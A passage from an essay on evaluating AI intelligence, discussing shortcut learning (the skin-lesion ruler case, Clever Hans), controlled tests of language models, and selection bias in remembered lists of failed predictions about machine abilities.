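Mitchell also warns that a system can be right for the wrong reason. One neural network was very good at classifying skin lesions as harmless or cancerous, but it relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often photographed cancerous lesions next to one.

She proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which she discusses Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been watching for the slight movements people made when his taps reached the right number.

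The best answer to Roitblat is that Pfungst discovered the horse's method without looking inside the horse. A single success doesn't reveal how a system works, but a series of successes and failures under different conditions can. Researchers could test the skin-lesion network the same way, by adding rulers to pictures of harmless lesions. If the network then calls them cancerous, it is not relying only on the lesion. A good control makes it harder for a system to pass by the wrong method, which moves a test from the 30% column towards the 1% column.

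Mitchell's own evidence that language models fail such controls is getting old. In 2025 researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. Every model they tested did substantially worse with such details. That was good evidence about those models, but somebody has to repeat the experiment on Fable 5.2 before applying the result to it.

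### Which predictions people remember

Lists of failed predictions can mislead even if every item is accurate, because a reader could easily conclude that people always underestimate machines. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* mentions chess, Go, recognizing objects in pictures, the bar exam and the Turing test, all tests that machines had passed. Alexander's list is similar.

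Mitchell's examples suggest the opposite. Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later there was a severe shortage of radiologists. Someone who read only her list would think that experts always overestimate machines.

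Both lists consist of failed predictions because people rarely write articles about predictions that still stand. Goldfeder and colleagues mention one that does, a test proposed in 2010 by Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen. People also seldom write down claims that seem obvious, such as that running a hospital would take general intelligence.

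The effect could be large. Suppose people had made 100 claims that some task needs general intelligence, and narrow programs had refuted 20 of them. If writers remembered 90% of the refuted claims and 10% of the rest, their lists would contain 18 refuted claims and 8 others. Such claims would seem to fail 69% of the time, although only 20% had been refuted so far.

But the true figure so far would also mislead, because a claim that has survived can still fail later. A claim from 2024 has had two years to fail, while Hofstadter's claim about chess has had 47. People can also distort the lists when they retell the claims, as they did when they exaggerated what Dreyfus had said about chess programs.

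A fair sample would need at least four things:

1. **A fixed source.** Researchers would choose it before looking for claims, for example every article about computers in two newspapers and two journals from 1960 to 2000. They would then collect every prediction in it, including the dull ones.
2. **The original wording.** They would separate claims that a task needs general intelligence from forecasts of when a machine would do it.
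3. **A definition of success.** Two people would decide separately what counts as doing each task before checking what machines have done. They would still know about famous cases such as Deep Blue, so this would reduce the bias without removing it.
4. **Equal time.** Each claim would get the same period, perhaps 25 years, and the researchers would report how many were still unmet at the end of it.

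Katja Grace's 2016 survey of AI researchers had some of these features. Its list of tasks was fixed before anyone knew the outcomes, but respondents estimated when machines would do the tasks, not whether the tasks would require general intelligence.

Even a fair sample of predictions might contain less evidence than its size suggests. Language models improved rapidly at translation, resolving pronouns and conversation because of the same few advances, so three failed predictions about those tasks would be closer to one independent piece of evidence than to three.
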